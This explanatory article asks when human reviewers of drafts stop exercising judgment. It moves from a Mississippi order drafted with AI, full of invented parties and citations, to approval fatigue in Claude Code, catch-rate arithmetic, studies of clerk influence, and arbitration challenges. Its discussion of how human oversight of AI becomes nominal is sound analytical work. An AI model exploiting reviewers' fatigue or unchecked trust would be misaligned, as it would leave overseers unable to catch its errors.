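# When does an AI-assisted human overseer stop exercising real judgment?

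## What is the difference between reviewing a draft and just signing it?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. Often the system prepares a text, a score or a proposed action, and a person simply approves or refuses it. This arrangement has long existed in law, where judges and arbitrators (private judges who sit by the parties' agreement) sign decisions that other people have drafted. The drafter is whoever or whatever prepares the text or recommendation, such as a clerk, one of the parties or an AI system. The reviewer is the person who can accept, change or reject it, and who answers for the result.

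A recent case from Mississippi involves both kinds of drafter. On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985, issued a temporary restraining order blocking a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) describes the order's errors. It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the statute four phrases that the statute does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist". It also stated, without evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court then replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a case that does not exist.

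In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk, a lawyer who researches and drafts for a judge, had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant. He said an early draft then went onto the docket without the several levels of review that his chambers normally apply. Wingate did not say in the letter whether he had read the draft himself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey also admitted that his staff had used AI to draft an order full of errors. In October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had later granted, and sent the case to a different judge.

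### Writing, checking and deciding

A judge's signature on an order could mean that the judge wrote the text, checked its statements against the case file, the statute and the cited cases, or decided the matter. Deciding means weighing who should win and why, and being ready to reject a draft that reaches the wrong result.

Wingate's letter relies on this distinction: he conceded faults in the writing and checking but maintained that he had made the decision himself. His earlier order had called the errors "clerical", and he explained that the word referred to facts that nobody had confirmed. He said the mistakes did not lie in the main legal reasoning or in "the ultimate judgment on the merits".

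A judge might hear the argument, tell a clerk to grant the motion for two stated reasons, and sign the ten pages that come back. That judge made the decision even though the clerk wrote the text. Another judge might receive a draft denying the motion and spend an evening moving paragraphs, cutting adjectives and correcting three dates, without once asking whether the motion should succeed. Despite the heavy edits, the decision is still the drafter's. So an override, in the sense that matters for oversight, means rejecting the draft or materially changing it, and polishing the prose does not count.

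A person can verify every citation in a ruling and never consider whether the other side had the better case. After the incident, Wingate required a second clerk to review every draft and printed copies of all cited cases to be attached to the final version. Those steps should catch an invented case, but they don't affect whether the judge weighs the arguments. A judge who weighs the arguments without checking the draft can also go wrong. Before a court grants a temporary restraining order, it asks, among other things, whether the plaintiffs face immediate harm, and the unsupported claim about three institutions cancelling programmes bears directly on that question. A judge who relied on it would have been deciding a somewhat different case from the one in the file. So the line between "clerical" errors and errors of judgment is less clear than the letter suggests.

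Nobody outside the chambers could tell which acts had taken place. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked at oral argument whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. The eventual opinion, which two of the three judges joined in full, blamed the misuse of the governing law on the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The remark is sarcastic, but the possibility it raises is real. Wingate kept the law blocked after the corrections and later granted the injunction. Those rulings fit equally well with a judge who had made up his mind before the draft existed and one who took the outcome from the draft and never reconsidered it.

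A reviewer who just signs has ceded judgment, meaning that their decision follows the draft regardless of the merits of the case. Where an organisation formally requires human approval but the humans have ceded judgment, the oversight is nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for something close to this, a formally supervised system whose reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The definition of ceded judgment is hard to apply because it depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different draft, which a single signature cannot show.

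### Judges, officials, raters and users

The same structure turns up well outside the courts, although the "draft" may not look like one.

Officials often get a score or a label rather than a draft they can improve. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people. According to GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights, front-line staff conducted a computer-based interview, the system gave each data entry between 0 and 8 points, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. The British Home Office's IPIC tool recommends which action to consider next in an immigration case. In such cases, the official can only check the inputs and decide whether the recommendation fits the particular person.

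People who rate AI outputs are reviewers too. Developers pay them to compare or grade a model's answers, then train the model towards the kind of answer that earned high grades. If a rater sees a machine's suggested grade first, that suggestion is the draft. When the rater accepts a wrong grade without judging the answer, the mistake affects more than one file because it becomes part of what the next model learns.

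Users also approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company reads the first figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people can push back when what they are reviewing invites thought. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because most single commands are harmless and a plan can be unwelcome in many ways, so even perfectly attentive users should reject plans more often.

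### What real review requires

Reviewers can give up their judgment without being lazy. Kasneci and Kasneci name five things a person needs to judge independently: time, evidence, expertise, authority and protection by the organisation, which amounts to the freedom to disagree.

A reviewer needs time to check the material behind a draft as well as read the draft itself, since a fluent draft reads well whether or not it is true. The reviewer also needs access to that material. A reader of the Mississippi order could find out that four declarations were missing from the record only by checking the record. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. They also divide competence into noticing a cue and interpreting it correctly. A developer may well see a command on the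 screen without realising that it wipes a database.

Authority means being able to stop or change the output in practice as well as on paper. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real way to do so.

Limits on the freedom to disagree are easier to miss, because a rule can allow officials to disagree but make it more work than agreeing. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the Home Office tool, found that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office says, in an account quoted by Britain's information regulator, the ICO, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. Both descriptions can be accurate. Even with no target to meet, an official at the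 end of a long list of cases can accept a recommendation in a second but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Wingate, a federal judge with life tenure and four decades of experience, had about as much authority, competence and freedom to disagree as any reviewer. He may have been short of time, as he mentioned a very busy docket. But part of the explanation for failures like this is usually psychological. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci, summarising earlier research, say that people accept AI recommendations too readily, especially when the output is fluent, the explanation polished or the checking laborious. Repetition makes this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people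 who click "approve" all day gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Automation bias differs from ceding judgment. The bias is a tendency to rely too much on automated output, and a person who has it may still stop a fair number of bad drafts. A reviewer without the bias can also cede judgment because the queue allows only twenty seconds per case. A reviewer who has watched a drafter get 500 routine cases right can reasonably read the next one quickly, but that is a judgment about the drafter, and it doesn't help the reviewer catch the case the drafter gets wrong.

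### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show whether reviewers are exercising judgment. If people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving drafts without really checking them. Telling these apart requires knowing which drafts were wrong. Each reviewed draft then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it was wrong and whether the reviewer approved it unchanged.

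| | The draft is wrong | The draft is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer overrides it** | caught error | false override |
| **Reviewer accepts it** | missed error | correct acceptance |

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts (the left-hand column) that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct drafts (the right-hand column) that the reviewer overrides.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 drafts and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 40 of the wrong drafts and, by mistake, 10 of the 950 correct ones. Reviewer B has stopped reading but still feels obliged to send some drafts back, so B overrides 50 at random. Since 5% of all drafts are wrong, B's 50 overrides will include 2.5 wrong drafts on average.

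| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts overridden, out of 50 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Correct drafts overridden, out of 950 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |
| False override rate | about 1% | 5% |

A and B look the same on a dashboard that shows only agreement, but their effects are very different. If each draft answers a yes-or-no question, so that an override flips the answer, 50 results would be wrong with no review at all. After A's review, 20 are wrong, because A missed 10 errors and spoiled 10 correct drafts. After B's review, 95 are wrong, so B does more harm than a colleague who signs everything unread, even though B looks more diligent.

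Neither rate is much use alone, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect catch rate. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Telling reviewers to be stricter may only make them override more drafts of both kinds, right and wrong, which raises both rates. The gap between the rates shows how well a reviewer tells right drafts from wrong ones. A's gap is about 79 percentage points, while B's is zero because B's overrides have nothing to do with whether the draft is right.

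The same arithmetic applies to the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, which could come from careful users who see very few bad commands. To measure the catch rate, Anthropic showed paid testers a planted dangerous command, and 13.6% of them caught it.

### How far the comparison with clerks goes

Much of the long record on ceded judgment concerns judges and their clerks, whose situation closely resembles AI oversight in some respects. A clerk's draft arrives finished, in the right style, with reasons attached. A busy judge can accept it with a signature, but rejecting it may take a day's work. Gaube and colleagues describe equivalent pressure in AI oversight, where productivity targets reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Deliberation is also private in both settings. The Fifth Circuit could examine the original Mississippi order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy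 to a later motion, after Wingate had removed it from public view. In the Yukos arbitration, Russia had to argue that an assistant had written much of the tribunal's decision without having access to the tribunal's deliberations.

Judges review clerks' drafts in lower volume and at a slower pace than people review AI output. A clerk takes days over a serious draft, the judge can ask questions along the way, and a chambers produces a limited number of rulings a year. Anthropic describes permission prompts that require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Findings about a judge who reads a few drafts a week may not apply to someone who sees one every few minutes, and if they mislead, they probably make AI oversight look better than it is.

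The errors in AI drafts are also unfamiliar. An experienced judge knows that clerks sometimes miss a recent case or overstate a holding, but rarely invent a plaintiff. When a person writes the draft, polished text is some evidence of careful work, and reviewers learn to slow down where the writing gets vague. That habit stops working with an AI system, which can write a fabricated declaration as smoothly as a real one. Gaube and colleagues add that the behaviour of AI systems can drift over time, so a reviewer's sense of where the weak spots are may go out of date.

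A clerk also has a professional duty. Wingate wrote in his letter that he took "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, but he could take no comparable step against Perplexity. A clerk with a career to protect has reasons to double-check a doubtful citation or tell the judge they are unsure, and a judge who relies on a clerk relies partly on those reasons. When the clerk has an AI system write the draft and doesn't verify it, the judge still trusts the draft as much as before, even though it no longer merits that trust.

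The last difference is scale across many courts. Different clerks make different mistakes. When one clerk misreads a statute, the error affects one judge and eventually conflicts with a ruling from a court that read the statute correctly. If a single AI system drafts for a hundred courtrooms, the same misreading can reach all of them in the same month. If every reviewer cedes judgment, they would sign a hundred consistent decisions, and that consistency would look like evidence that the reading was correct.

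## Do the clerks who write the drafts change what judges decide?

US federal judges rarely write the first drafts of the opinions they sign. A federal appeals judge usually employs four law clerks, many of whom stay only a year. For *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges*, Gulati and Posner (2016) interviewed 75 of these judges, mostly by telephone, and sorted them into three types.

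In the standard arrangement, an editing judge tells a clerk how the case should come out, lets the clerk write the opinion and then edits it. An authoring judge writes the draft and gives it to a clerk, who suggests changes and looks for issues that need more research. A delegating judge also edits clerks' drafts, but leaves some of the office management to a senior clerk, often one who stays for many years. The word "delegating" can mislead, because this judge hands over management and the clerk doesn't necessarily decide anything.

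Clerks can influence a judge's decision before they draft the opinion. They write bench memos, which summarise a case for the judge before the hearing and often recommend a result. A judge who edits a clerk's draft has settled the outcome before the draft exists, but the clerk's memo may have shaped that decision. The judge may then tell the clerk to write an opinion that agrees with the memo.

### How common is it for clerks to draft?

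In a survey of appeals judges reported in *Surgeons or Scribes?* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2014), 94.9% delegated drafting to their clerks. In a separate survey by the same team, 97.4% of federal trial judges did so. Both figures appear in *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?* (Holvast and Mascini, 2020). People often repeat a looser claim, that 95% of federal judges leave the drafting to clerks. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* attributes that number to "one study", and *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), by the legal journalist David Lat, applies it to all the federal judges surveyed. Lat's footnote cites a 1980 book, apparently by mistake, but the page number fits *Surgeons or Scribes?*, which covered only appeals judges.

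So the popular figure is about right, but it counts judges who delegate drafting, whether they rewrite every page or change nothing.

Lat cites a 1976 study in which judges on the federal appeals court for the western states still wrote most of their own opinions. Caseloads have grown enormously since then. Judge Beverly Martin, who sat on another appeals court, calculated that each active judge there took part in an average of 723 decisions on the merits in one year, or about two for every day of the year. Customs also differ between countries. In an earlier study of Dutch district courts, Holvast found that an assistant had drafted all 62 of the judgments she examined, whereas courts in England and Australia appear to consider the practice improper.

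### Rehnquist's denial and Posner's worry

William Rehnquist, who clerked at the US Supreme Court and later became its chief justice, said it was unreasonable to suppose that an eminent lawyer would "consciously abandon his own views" because a recent graduate told him to. He was ruling out only a conscious change of mind. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) quotes the remark but also lists Rehnquist among the former clerks who described a less visible kind of influence. A justice who relies on a clerk to read the briefs and research the law may not notice when the clerk's politics have slanted the summary.

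Richard Posner, an appeals judge and Gulati's co-author, wrote his own opinions. In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013), he argued that whoever writes first "controls the final product to a degree the editor will not realize". He gives two reasons in the passages Lat quotes. Judges who edit a draft tend to keep its structure, its authorities and much of its language. They also miss what they would have discovered by writing, since some arguments look sound until someone tries to set them out in full.

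Posner describes how a clerk's drafting could produce a wrong result. The judges hear a case and vote. While drafting the opinion, the clerk finds a problem that nobody had noticed, perhaps one that the clerk's own memo should have raised. Admitting it would be embarrassing, and the clerk thinks the job is to defend the outcome the judge has chosen, so the clerk leaves the problem out of the draft. The judge then reads a persuasive opinion that supports the judge's vote and has no reason to reconsider. The omission causes the harm, even though the clerk hasn't pushed the judge toward any outcome.

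Judges adjust for inexperienced drafters. Donald Molloy, a federal trial judge, interviewed 26 trial and magistrate judges for *Designated Hitters, Pinch Hitters, and Bat Boys* (2019). All believed in an "August Effect", a period of weaker work when new clerks arrive each summer, and Molloy concludes that new clerks need closer supervision. But judges can only take this precaution if they know when a drafter is likely to be unreliable.

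### Measuring influence at the Supreme Court

A clerk's influence on votes is hard to measure because justices choose their clerks. If a conservative justice hires conservative clerks and votes conservatively, the clerks may have had no effect. Bonica and colleagues needed to measure each clerk's politics and separate them from the justice's own.

For the first, they used political donations. They placed candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative based on which donors the candidates shared, then scored each donor by the candidates that person supported. They found donations for 72% of the 1,599 people who clerked at the court during the period they studied. Most had donated only after their clerkships, so the measure assumes a person's politics stay fairly stable.

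For the second, they relied on the fact that justices hire clerks well in advance. In a survey the researchers ran, former clerks reported receiving their offers ten months before they started, on average. A group of clerks can therefore reflect the justice's views at the time of hiring, but shouldn't reflect a change of mind that came later. The researchers compared each justice's votes in one annual term with the same justice's votes in the next:

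*change in conservative vote share = β × change in clerks' ideology + change in the justice's own views*

Here β is the clerks' influence. Nobody can observe the equation's last term directly, and the estimate of β is reliable only if that term is unrelated to the change in clerks. This is plausible because justices hire clerks early, once the researchers allow for long-run trends in each justice's voting.

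Using votes from 1960 to 2009, they estimated that making a justice's clerks one standard deviation more conservative raised the justice's conservative vote share by about 1 percentage point. A standard deviation here is the typical spread in politics among American donors. They also compared the term when a justice had the most conservative clerks with the term when the same justice had the most liberal.

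| Type of case | How the researchers identified it | Increase in conservative votes with the most conservative clerks |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | All votes coded as liberal or conservative | 4% |
| High-profile | Front page of the *New York Times* | 17% |
| Legally significant | Rated "major" by *Congressional Quarterly* | 22% |
| Closely divided | Disagreement among the justices | 12% |

These are relative increases. Justices cast conservative votes about 47% of the time, so a 4% increase means roughly two extra conservative votes in every hundred. Outside the high-profile and legally significant cases, the estimated effect was close to zero.

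The timing is evidence that the clerks caused the difference. Clerks who worked for the same justice one or two terms earlier or later had no detectable association with the votes. A slow change in the justice's views should have shown up in those terms too. An earlier study by Peppers and Zorn, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party loyalties of 532 former clerks and estimated that clerks had about a third as much effect as the justices' own ideology. Bonica and colleagues object that this method can mistake a justice's changing views for the influence of clerks.

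Their own estimate may be too low, however. They simulated the effect of the missing donation records, assuming the records were missing at random, and the result was consistent with a true effect about twice as large. The study also detects only political influence. It would miss a clerk who persuaded a justice to adopt a mistaken reading of a technical rule, unless the mistake happened to fit the clerk's politics.

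### Persuasion or delegation?

Bonica and colleagues describe two ways a clerk could change a justice's vote. Under delegation, the justice hands over part of the work and, in effect, some of the decision. Under persuasion, the clerk argues for a result and the justice comes to agree. The researchers reason that delegation should matter most in minor cases, where a justice is least engaged, and persuasion in close or important ones, where the justice is unsure and the clerk cares about the result. They found the influence in the close and important cases, so they favour persuasion as the explanation, although they call the evidence suggestive.

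Easy cases may leave no room for influence of any kind, so the researchers reran the analysis without unanimous decisions. The pattern for high-profile and legally significant cases still held.

A more serious problem is that the absence of an effect in minor cases is weak evidence against delegation. Clerks' politics can affect votes only where liberal and conservative clerks would recommend different results, and those cases are more likely to be the famous and divisive ones. In a dull dispute about tax procedure, which has little to do with politics, both would probably recommend the same result. The study would then find no influence even if the justice exercised no judgment and signed whatever the clerk recommended.

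A better test would be whether clerks have more influence over justices who delegate more. The researchers' estimates suggested that they do, but were too uncertain to rule out no difference. An earlier version of the study, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2017), *Influence and Ideology in the American Judiciary*, explains that this is because only four justices in the sample did not have clerks write first drafts, so there were very few to compare the others with.

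The two routes can also be hard to tell apart within a single case. In 1963, when Posner was clerking for Justice William Brennan, he apparently misunderstood his instructions in *Sanders v. United States* and drafted an opinion reaching the opposite result from the one the justices had agreed on. The draft convinced Brennan and his colleagues, and they changed their votes. Posner later warned that drafts could affect outcomes, and this one clearly did. But the justices had already formed their own view and gave it up after reading an argument against it, as judges are supposed to do when an argument is good.

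### An experiment with Dutch judges

Dutch district courts employ judicial assistants in a shared pool rather than assigning each to a particular judge, and the job can last a whole career. A new judge may well work with an assistant who has been there for decades, the reverse of the American pairing of an experienced judge with a recent graduate.

Holvast and Mascini surveyed 80 Dutch judges who handle administrative cases. About 61% said their clerk had a considerable or very considerable influence on the outcome of a recent case. They also said they seldom adopted an entire draft unchanged. These self-reports are weak evidence, since judges may not notice a clerk's influence or want to admit it.

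The researchers therefore ran an experiment. A mayor had ordered a mother and her three children evicted after drugs were found in their home, and each judge rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to suspend the eviction. Some judges read only the case. Others also read an assistant's memo that emphasised either the facts favouring the family or those favouring the mayor. The memos didn't openly recommend a result, because the researchers thought that judges who knew the subject of the survey might resist an explicit suggestion.

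Judges who read no memo gave an average answer of 5.3. Those who read the memo favouring the family averaged 7.0, which was clearly higher. Those who read the memo favouring the mayor averaged 5.0, too close to 5.3 to count as a difference. Which version a judge read accounted for about 17% of the variation in the answers.

Because the researchers assigned the memos at random, this is more direct evidence of influence than the Supreme Court votes. But the main analysis covered only 63 judges, only about 27% of those invited had taken part in the survey, and everyone judged the same invented case. The researchers designed that case to leave room for discretion, so neither answer was wrong. The experiment shows that a memo's emphasis can influence judges, but not whether they would have rejected a memo that misstated the facts.

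In a companion study, Mascini and Holvast (2020) found that assistants' influence was related to how risky judges thought it was to rely on assistants, but not to time pressure, the complexity of the case or whether a panel decided it. This suggests that a lighter workload alone would not make Dutch judges rely on their assistants less.

### When several judges rely on one memo

The US Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear and accepts only 1–2% of petitions. To save work, participating justices pool their clerks. One clerk reads each petition and sends every justice in the pool a memo with a summary and a recommendation on whether to take the case. A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?* describes this work as part of the clerks' job. In a survey that Holvast and Mascini cite, former clerks said they had the most influence at this screening stage.

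The legal scholar David Stras compared the memos with the justices' decisions. According to Holvast and Mascini, the two agreed in 98–99% of all petitions. The court rejects nearly all petitions, so a clerk who recommended rejecting every one without reading any would agree with the court about as often. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that the justices' oversight was nominal. Among the cases the court accepted, agreement was only 66–74%, which means the justices went against the memo in at least a quarter of them.

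This is good evidence that the justices hadn't ceded judgment entirely, but it covers only one kind of mistake. If a memo wrongly recommends rejection and the justices follow it, the petition is lost among thousands of others and nobody counts the error, so we don't know what share of wrong recommendations the justices catch.

Another study that Holvast and Mascini describe found that a justice was less likely to follow a memo when the clerk who wrote it had very different politics. That could mean justices read such memos more sceptically, which would be sensible when they know the drafter's slant. Holvast and Mascini also suggest that clerks may write what they expect a justice to accept.

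Sharing bench memos also weakens the protection that comes from having several judges. Lat points out in *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks* (2026) that a clerk's error on an appeals court has to get past the other judges and their clerks. Suppose each of three judges would miss a mistake 30% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it in only about 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all rely on one memo that leaves the problem out, and none of them checks beyond it, the second and third judges add no protection. Above the Law reports that some appeals courts let judges share bench memos but allowed those who disliked the practice to opt out. A judge who opts out gives the case a separate reading.

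### Why influence is not the same as ceded judgment

A judge who changes their mind because a clerk found a decisive precedent has been influenced and has also judged well. A judge who had ceded judgment would have followed the clerk even if the precedent had been irrelevant. Neither the donation study nor the Dutch experiment could tell these two judges apart, because neither included recommendations known to be wrong.

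The effects are small enough to rule out that judges in general just do what their clerks want. If Supreme Court justices voted as their clerks wished, replacing the most liberal group of clerks with the most conservative one should change far more than two votes in a hundred. The Dutch judges moved by less than two points on a ten-point scale. But these are averages, and they could include a few judges who follow every memo and many who follow none. A judge can also cede judgment without any measurable effect, if the clerk recommends what the judge would have decided anyway.

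Lat's 2026 article describes what six former clerks of Eleanor Ross, a federal trial judge in Atlanta, told a committee investigating her over other misconduct. They said she rarely, if ever, made substantive edits to their orders in civil cases and didn't tell them beforehand how she was inclined to rule. Several times, she told a clerk to file an order within minutes of receiving it. Ross answered that reviewing drafts closely once they were written was the most efficient way to handle her caseload. The clerks' account troubled the committee, but it cleared her of misconduct in supervising them.

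A judge who gives the clerk no direction beforehand has to decide the case while reading the draft, and a few minutes is rarely enough unless the case is easy.

Many cases are easy, which makes it hard to interpret how often judges follow a clerk's recommendations. One former clerk told Lat that in more than three years, across three clerkships, he could recall only one time a judge overruled his recommendation. Another estimated that 90% of cases "decide themselves".

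A wrong recommendation is more informative. Josh Blackman, a law professor, told Lat that as a clerk he once advised his judge to rule on a new legal question in a complex commercial dispute. He had overlooked that the issue had been waived, so the court shouldn't have considered it. The judge accepted the recommendation, and the losing side's lawyers caught the mistake. This doesn't prove the judge had ceded judgment, since a careful reader can also miss a waiver, but a judge who missed most such errors would be hard to defend.

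## Where do courts draw the line between help with drafting and giving up the decision?

The loser of an arbitration usually can't appeal on the ground that the arbitrators misread the law or the facts. A court can set aside an award (the tribunal's binding decision) only on narrow grounds, most of which concern how the arbitrators reached it. Losing parties therefore sometimes argue that somebody else made the decision, and judges have had to say what would prove this. The largest case of this kind concerned about $50 billion.

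### An assistant who billed 2,625 hours

Yukos, a Russian oil company, went bankrupt in 2006 after the state made large tax demands and auctioned off one of its main production companies. Three of its shareholders took Russia to arbitration, and in July 2014 the tribunal ordered Russia to pay them just over $50 billion. The arbitration had its seat in The Hague, so Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards. It argued, among other things, that the three arbitrators had let a fourth person do their work.

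Živković recounts in *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* that the chairman, Yves Fortier, told the parties in 2005 that Martin Valasek would help the tribunal with administration and liaison. Valasek billed 3,006 hours and about €970,000. He billed 2,625 of those hours after the hearings on jurisdiction, while the tribunal was hearing the merits and preparing the final awards. Puertas and Álvarez report in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal’s Secretaries* that the arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours each in that phase.

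Russia argued that administrative work could not explain the difference, since two staff members of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, had already spent more than 5,200 hours on it. The tribunal refused to give a breakdown of Valasek's work because this would reveal its confidential deliberations. Russia took the refusal as an admission that he had taken part in the deliberations.

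Russia also hired two linguists, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, who used stylometry to compare writing habits in the awards statistically with those in earlier texts by Valasek and each arbitrator. Chaski concluded with more than 95% certainty that Valasek had written at least 60–70% of the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages. Daelemans was equally certain of a share of at least 41%. Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Rainey and Sharma, two barristers who analysed the case, call the exercise "sterile" for a long award that several people drafted and redrafted.

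### Why proof of authorship wasn't enough

In 2016 a district court annulled the awards because it found no valid agreement to arbitrate, so it never ruled on Valasek's role. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2020 and had to address the issue. It accepted for the sake of argument that he had contributed heavily to the three chapters, but still rejected the challenge. The court reasoned that the linguists could identify who probably wrote a passage, but not whether the writer did so "on his own authority or on the instructions" of someone else.

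The order of events matters too. Rainey and Sharma note that Valasek could have written the chapters after the arbitrators had reached their conclusions, only to record them. A draft written after the decision can't have caused it, and an estimate of who wrote the chapters doesn't show whether the draft or the decision came first.

Russia had suggested that an assistant could write memos summarising the arguments but could not draft the decisive parts of an award. Puertas and Álvarez explain that the court rejected this distinction because arbitrators have to check both kinds of text for correctness and completeness. By signing, the arbitrators had taken responsibility for whatever Valasek drafted, and Russia had not argued, let alone shown, that they accepted his drafts indiscriminately. A breach would be serious enough for annulment if the tribunal had delegated the substantive decisions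 or final responsibility for parts of the awards.

The court drew no conclusion from the hours, because organising and summarising the arguments in such an enormous case could take a very long time. It agreed that the tribunal should have told the parties more about Valasek's role but did not think the failure justified annulment.

Accepting drafts indiscriminately is very close to giving up judgment, so the court was asking the right question, but the evidence for its answer was weaker. Arbitrators who signed 600 pages unread would also have taken responsibility for them, so taking responsibility for a text doesn't show that they checked it. Russia had also offered to question Valasek about his hours and his contribution to the tribunal's decision-making. The court refused because it had already assumed he wrote the drafts. But Russia already had evidence of authorship and needed evidence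 of how the arbitrators had treated the drafts, which Valasek was one of the few people who might have known.

Vlas (2021), the Advocate General who advised the Dutch Supreme Court on the appeal, thought the ruling should stand. He accepted that signatures alone don't prove that arbitrators did their job personally, and he would find a breach if a tribunal had "blindly adopted" its secretary's text. But the challenger has to prove that this happened. He acknowledged that this is never easy, but thought the seriousness of the accusation justified the difficulty.

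The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed the complaint about Valasek in a few lines, using a power to reject complaints without giving reasons. The Hague ruling on the tribunal's mandate became final, according to the court's summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021). The Supreme Court sent the case to the Amsterdam court over a separate allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Amsterdam court rejected Russia's remaining argument in February 2024, by which time interest had raised the debt above $60 billion, according to RFE/RL's *Dutch Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Against Order To Pay Over $50 Billion*. Russia lost its last Dutch appeal in October 2025 (AP, 2025). The shareholders were still trying to enforce the awards in England in 2026 (High Court of England and Wales, *Hulley Enterprises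 Ltd v. The Russian Federation*, 2026).

The Supreme Court gave no reasons, so the fullest judicial reasoning is still in the 2020 ruling. The judges who wrote that ruling said they weren't setting a general test.

### A misdirected email in London

In March 2016 the chairman of another tribunal tried to forward a party's letter to his secretary with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?", but mistakenly sent it to a paralegal at that party's law firm. The party tried to have all three arbitrators removed. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), whose rules governed the case, removed the chairman over remarks he had made at a conference, but rejected the complaint about the secretary. The party then asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators.

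Its main evidence was the time that each person had spent on three procedural decisions. Popplewell (2017), in *P v Q and Ors*, gives the hours:

| Decision | Secretary | Chairman | Other two arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing documents with a related arbitration | 9 | 8.6 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Refusing to pause the case | 14 | 10 | 2 and 4.75 |
| Ordering a party to account for its document search | 33 | 45 | 10 and 13.5 |

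Popplewell compared the hours spent with the work each decision required. The document-sharing order was six pages long and mostly recorded what the parties had agreed. The refusal to pause the case dealt with a repeat application and contained about three pages of analysis. The last decision was 64 pages long, but most of it summarised the arguments, and much of the reasoning was repetitive. He found that the arbitrators had spent enough time on all three, and if a decision-maker's own time was sufficient, little could be inferred from the secretary's hours.

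This is a better use of time records than Russia's comparison in the Yukos case. An arbitrator who spends 1,661 hours on a dispute has had plenty of time to form a view, however long the assistant worked. The hours would be stronger evidence against the arbitrator if they were too few for anyone to have read the material. Time records can rule out independent judgment but can't prove it, since a person can spend a long time on a case and still follow the draft.

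Popplewell held that a tribunal secretary's help must not interfere with each arbitrator's duty to bring "personal and independent judgment" to the decision, taking account of both sides' arguments and using reasonable diligence. An arbitrator may therefore hear a secretary's opinion, as a judge may hear a clerk's. He thought it safest never to ask a secretary for a view on the merits, because of the risk of inappropriate influence, but held that departing from best practice was not in itself a reason to remove an arbitrator. He accepted the chairman's explanation that the email had only asked for a status update, but even a request for the secretary's opinion would not have proved that the chairman had given up the decision.

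He also thought the danger might be greater for arbitrators without judicial training, since judges are used to deciding independently with clerks' help. But a memo's emphasis could still sway the judges in the Dutch experiment with judicial assistants, which gives some reason for caution about this comparison.

The two arbitrators denied rubber-stamping the chairman's drafts. They said they had read the papers and formed a preliminary view before his drafts arrived. If so, this is stronger evidence of judgment than their timesheets, because a view formed before seeing a draft can't have come from it. The only evidence for this was their own account, but the challenger did not dispute their honesty, and Popplewell wrote that their account should have ended the matter.

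For this he relied on *Sonatrach v Statoil* (2014), in which Algeria's state energy company challenged an award of more than $500 million, arguing in part that the arbitrators had delegated their work to a secretary, which the tribunal expressly denied. Brick Court Chambers reports in *Half a billion dollar arbitral award upheld* (2014) that Mr Justice Flaux rejected the challenge. According to Puertas and Álvarez, the judge found no proof that the secretary had taken part in the deliberations and could not infer it.

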